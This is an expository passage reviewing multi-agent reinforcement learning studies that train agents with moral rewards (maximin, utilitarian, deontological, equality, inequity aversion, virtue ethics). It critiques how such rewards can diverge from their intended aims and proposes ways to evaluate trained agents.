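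Putting maximin into a reward also gives it a numerical weight against other outcomes. An agent loses 1 point if it dies and gains 0.4 each time it raises the minimum, so three such gains outweigh a death in its total reward. Nothing in Rawls's theory supports that weighting. Woodgate and colleagues recognise that a single reward scale allows such implicit comparisons, and they suggest combining it in future with explicit measures to prevent unethical outcomes.

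### Four moral rewards in the prisoner's dilemma

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, compared several moral rewards in the same game. Their agents play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given at the start. A selfish agent learns from its own payoff, *r*₁, while the moral agents learn from one of these rewards instead:

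- **Utilitarian:** the sum of both players' payoffs, *r*₁ + *r*₂
- **Deontological:** −5 for defecting against a partner that cooperated last time, and otherwise 0
- **Equality:** 1 − |*r*₁ − *r*₂| / (*r*₁ + *r*₂)
- **Kindness:** 5 for cooperating, and otherwise 0

For two players, the equality reward is 1 minus twice the Gini index. The table shows what each agent receives in the four outcomes, assuming its partner cooperated last time.

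| Agent's move, partner's move | Payoffs | Utilitarian | Deontological | Equality | Kindness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0, 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4, 0 | 4 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 2 | −5 | 1 | 0 |

An equality agent is rewarded for making the same move as its partner, so it is indifferent between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. If it expects the partner to cooperate with probability *q*, its expected reward is *q* for cooperating and 1 − *q* for defecting, so it should cooperate only with partners that are more likely than not to cooperate. Two equality agents that start by expecting each other to defect could defect forever and receive the highest possible reward in every round.

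The utilitarian and kindness rewards both favour cooperation whatever the partner does, but they measure different things. A kindness agent receives 5 points for cooperating regardless of the result, even if cooperating means fixing prices.

### What mixed populations learned

Tennant and colleagues also studied populations that mix agents with different moral rewards. They added four antisocial types, each with the opposite aim to one of the moral types. For example, an anti-utilitarian agent tries to minimize the total payoff, and an aggressive one earns points for defecting. Each population had 16 agents, eight of one type and one of each of the other eight types. In every episode, each agent saw everyone's latest move, chose a partner and played one round. The researchers ran each population 20 times for 30,000 episodes.

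Populations with a utilitarian or kind majority reached the highest cooperation, about 70% by the end. Those with a deontological majority reached about 60%, and those with an equality-seeking majority cooperated less.

The equality-seeking majority produced the most equal payoffs. Tennant and colleagues measured equality with the same formula they had used as the reward, so we would expect this result from successful training. But the average equality score never rose above 0.7. It would have been 0.5 if every agent had tossed a coin to choose its move, so the training was only partly successful. Mutual defection contributed as much to the score as mutual cooperation.

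Equality was also generally high in populations dominated by anti-utilitarian or aggressive agents, because they mostly defected against one another. Someone who saw only the equality scores could easily have mistaken agents that aimed to make everyone do badly for agents that aimed to be fair.

The deontological agents show how following a rule can defeat its purpose. They learned to cooperate nearly all the time, but they preferred to play with antisocial partners who exploited them. Agents chose a random move 5% of the time, so even a committed cooperator would defect in about one game in 40. It lost 5 points for this if its partner had cooperated last time, but nothing if the partner had defected, so the safest way to avoid breaking the rule was to choose partners that defected.

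As a result, the deontological agents received the lowest game payoffs of any type, although they did well by their own moral reward in many populations, and the agents that exploited them prospered. Tennant and colleagues call the deontological agents' behaviour self-sabotaging and warn that introducing such agents could promote antisocial behaviour and inequality. A score based on how rarely agents broke the rule would not have shown this problem.

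In the population with an equality-seeking majority, selfish agents learned to cooperate nearly 40% of the time, while in most other populations they learned to defect almost always. The majority's reward did not guarantee this benefit, and an assessor who looked only at the majority's own choices would underestimate its influence.

### Envy and guilt

The idea of rewarding agents for equality has an older source in economics. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a model of people who dislike inequality. In its simplest form, an agent with reward *rᵢ* in a group of *N* learns from:

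*Uᵢ* = *rᵢ* − *α* × (total amount by which others are ahead) / (*N* − 1) − *β* × (total amount by which others are behind) / (*N* − 1)

The researchers describe the *α* term as a simple model of envy and the *β* term as a simple model of guilt. Agents in their games receive rewards at different times, so the agents compare running totals in which older rewards gradually count for less. The strongest results came from an *α* of 5 and a *β* of 0.05, which made the penalty for being behind a hundred times as large as the penalty for being ahead by the same amount.

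Hughes and colleagues tested the agents in groups of five in Cleanup and Harvest, the two apple-picking games. Guilt worked best in Cleanup. When all five agents had it, two of them consistently cleaned the river and the group collected far more apples. An agent that is ahead can quickly reduce its guilt by cleaning, because cleaning produces apples for the others.

Envy worked best in Harvest, where agents could fine one another. A fine took 1 point from the agent imposing it and 50 from its target. A single envious agent could stop the others from stripping the land, but the group lost a huge number of points to fines.

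A small example shows why envious agents might be so destructive. Suppose one agent has 10 points and the other four have 2 each. With the weights above, and ignoring the adjustment for time, each poorer agent has a *U* of −8. If one of them fines the leader, its points fall to 1 and the leader's to −40, but its *U* rises to about −3.3. The group's total falls from 18 to −33 and the distribution becomes much more unequal, yet the agent gains by its own measure because far less of the inequality is now at its expense.

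These experiments are evidence that concern about inequality can increase the agents' total reward, even though the reward for equality doesn't depend on that total. They also suggest that the reason has little to do with fairness. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the envy or guilt signal, its benefits disappeared. They conclude that the signal works as an early warning, because it attaches a penalty to overuse or free-riding long before the resource runs out. An early warning unrelated to fairness might have worked too.

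### Training agents to be virtuous

*Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (Stenseke, 2022) builds moral language more deeply into the agents. They live on a central island and cross bridges to look for food, which grows on only one of four other islands at a time. An agent that doesn't know where the food is can ask another, which may tell the truth or lie. An agent that falls into the water can call for help, but a rescuer may also drown. Hungry agents can beg for food.

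These choices depend on three virtues, honesty, courage and generosity, each represented by a number between −1 and 1. Stenseke follows Aristotle and treats a virtue as a balance between two extremes, so courage lies between cowardice and recklessness. In a given situation, the agent multiplies its input by a weight and acts in the more generous or courageous way if the result reaches a threshold. It then strengthens or weakens the virtue according to how the outcome affected its "eudaimonia", the Greek word for flourishing.

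The designer decides what counts as eudaimonia. One of Stenseke's examples is receiving more praise and less blame from other agents. Praise could be a useful guide in a society with good standards, but agents trained on it in a gang of thieves would learn to steal.

Stenseke reports that the agents learn to tackle cooperation problems while displaying core features of virtue ethics, including moral character and the pursuit of eudaimonia. The cooperation is an experimental result, but the claim about virtue ethics depends heavily on names that the designer chose. Each agent has a number called "courage" before it has learned anything, and it counts as pursuing eudaimonia because the designer gave its reward that name.

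Stenseke also proposes that an agent should treat another as a moral exemplar if both have the same kind of eudaimonia and the other has more of it. If eudaimonia means praise, an agent that becomes popular through flattery would count as an exemplar. The rule effectively builds the identity reading into the agents, since it defines the best agent as the one with the highest score. The number of agents that drown or starve would be a better test of agents trained on praise. It would also show whether they had become too selfless, because Stenseke points out that reckless rescues and giving away one's last food can increase deaths.

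### Whether training produces explicit ethical agents

Defenders of these methods can stop relying on the population score and appeal instead to how each agent makes decisions. On this view, an agent that represents a moral principle and acts on it is an explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense, even if its society scores badly. This is sensible because it bases the claim about ethics on how the agents decide, but trained agents may not actually decide this way.

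RAWL·E trains its agents with an ethics module that calculates who is worst off, but this doesn't show that the agents apply the principle themselves. The module runs after an agent has acted, and its only effect is to change the reward. A neural network chooses the action. If the designers stopped the training and deleted the module, the agents would make the same choices.

The network might have learned to represent maximin, because it can observe every agent's well-being. The norms that emerged are mixed evidence for this. One was to throw a berry when the agent has high health and some berries while its neighbour has low well-being, which fits maximin fairly well. Another, more general norm was to throw whenever health is high. Suppose all four agents are healthy and the thrower is slightly worse off than the rest. Under the general norm it would throw a berry, although maximin requires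 it to keep the berry. Woodgate and colleagues obtained the general norm by merging more specific ones, so it may oversimplify what the agents do. They could check by putting agents in this situation and seeing whether they throw.

An agent would have a better claim to be explicit if it predicted how each action would affect the worst-off and used those predictions to choose. It might still behave badly, since the deontological agents kept their rule almost perfectly and yet sought out partners who made the population worse. A defender who relies on explicit reasoning therefore has to show both that agents reason from a principle and that the principle works well among other agents.

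### Testing agents after training

Vishwanath and colleagues describe the systematic evaluation of ethical learning agents as an open problem. Some practical steps would strengthen the evidence from trained populations, and researchers have already taken a few of them.

The simplest approach is to keep some measures out of the reward. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, agents learned from a combination of their own and others' rewards that also favoured equality. In a difficult version of Cleanup for two agents, the researchers measured how evenly each pair divided the cleaning, which earned no reward. These agents averaged 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Selfish pairs scored 0, and so did pairs trained on the group's average reward, because in every run one agent cleaned while the other only ate. The reward concerned apples, so the more even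 division of cleaning is evidence that the training affected more than the behaviour it rewarded.

A hidden measure is useful only if good and bad populations score differently on it. In the same researchers' test on Harvest, equality was easy to achieve. Selfish agents had the highest equality score, 0.99, even though they nearly stripped the land. The agents trained for altruism and fairness scored 0.96 while collecting almost 50% more apples.

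Researchers can also turn a measure into a target without putting it in the reward. If they try fifty settings and publish the one with the best equality score, they have selected for equality, just as training would. They should therefore choose the final measures in advance and not check them until the settings are fixed.

Another step is to stop the training and move the agents to a different environment. Agents that learned to share berries could face a shortage, or a newcomer that takes without giving. Changing the agents' partners matters as much as changing their environment. Hughes and colleagues found that guilty agents were easy to exploit and cooperated successfully only when nearly all the agents around them were guilty too. A designer who tested them only in their training group would miss this. For equality-seeking agents, an obvious test is to introduce partners that have been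 defecting and see whether cooperation continues.

Finally, people who did not design the reward should judge what the agents do. They should see records of individual encounters as well as averages, and give their verdict before learning the score. If the system affects people, some of those people should be among the judges. Judges may disagree or overlook things, but they can recognise problems that nobody thought to measure. A judge who read the records of Tennant and colleagues' deontological population would see that cooperative agents kept returning to the same exploiters, and would probably ask what was wrong with the cooperative agents. If the designers then used the judges' ratings as the next reward, they would need new judges, because the agents would now be learning to please the original judges.
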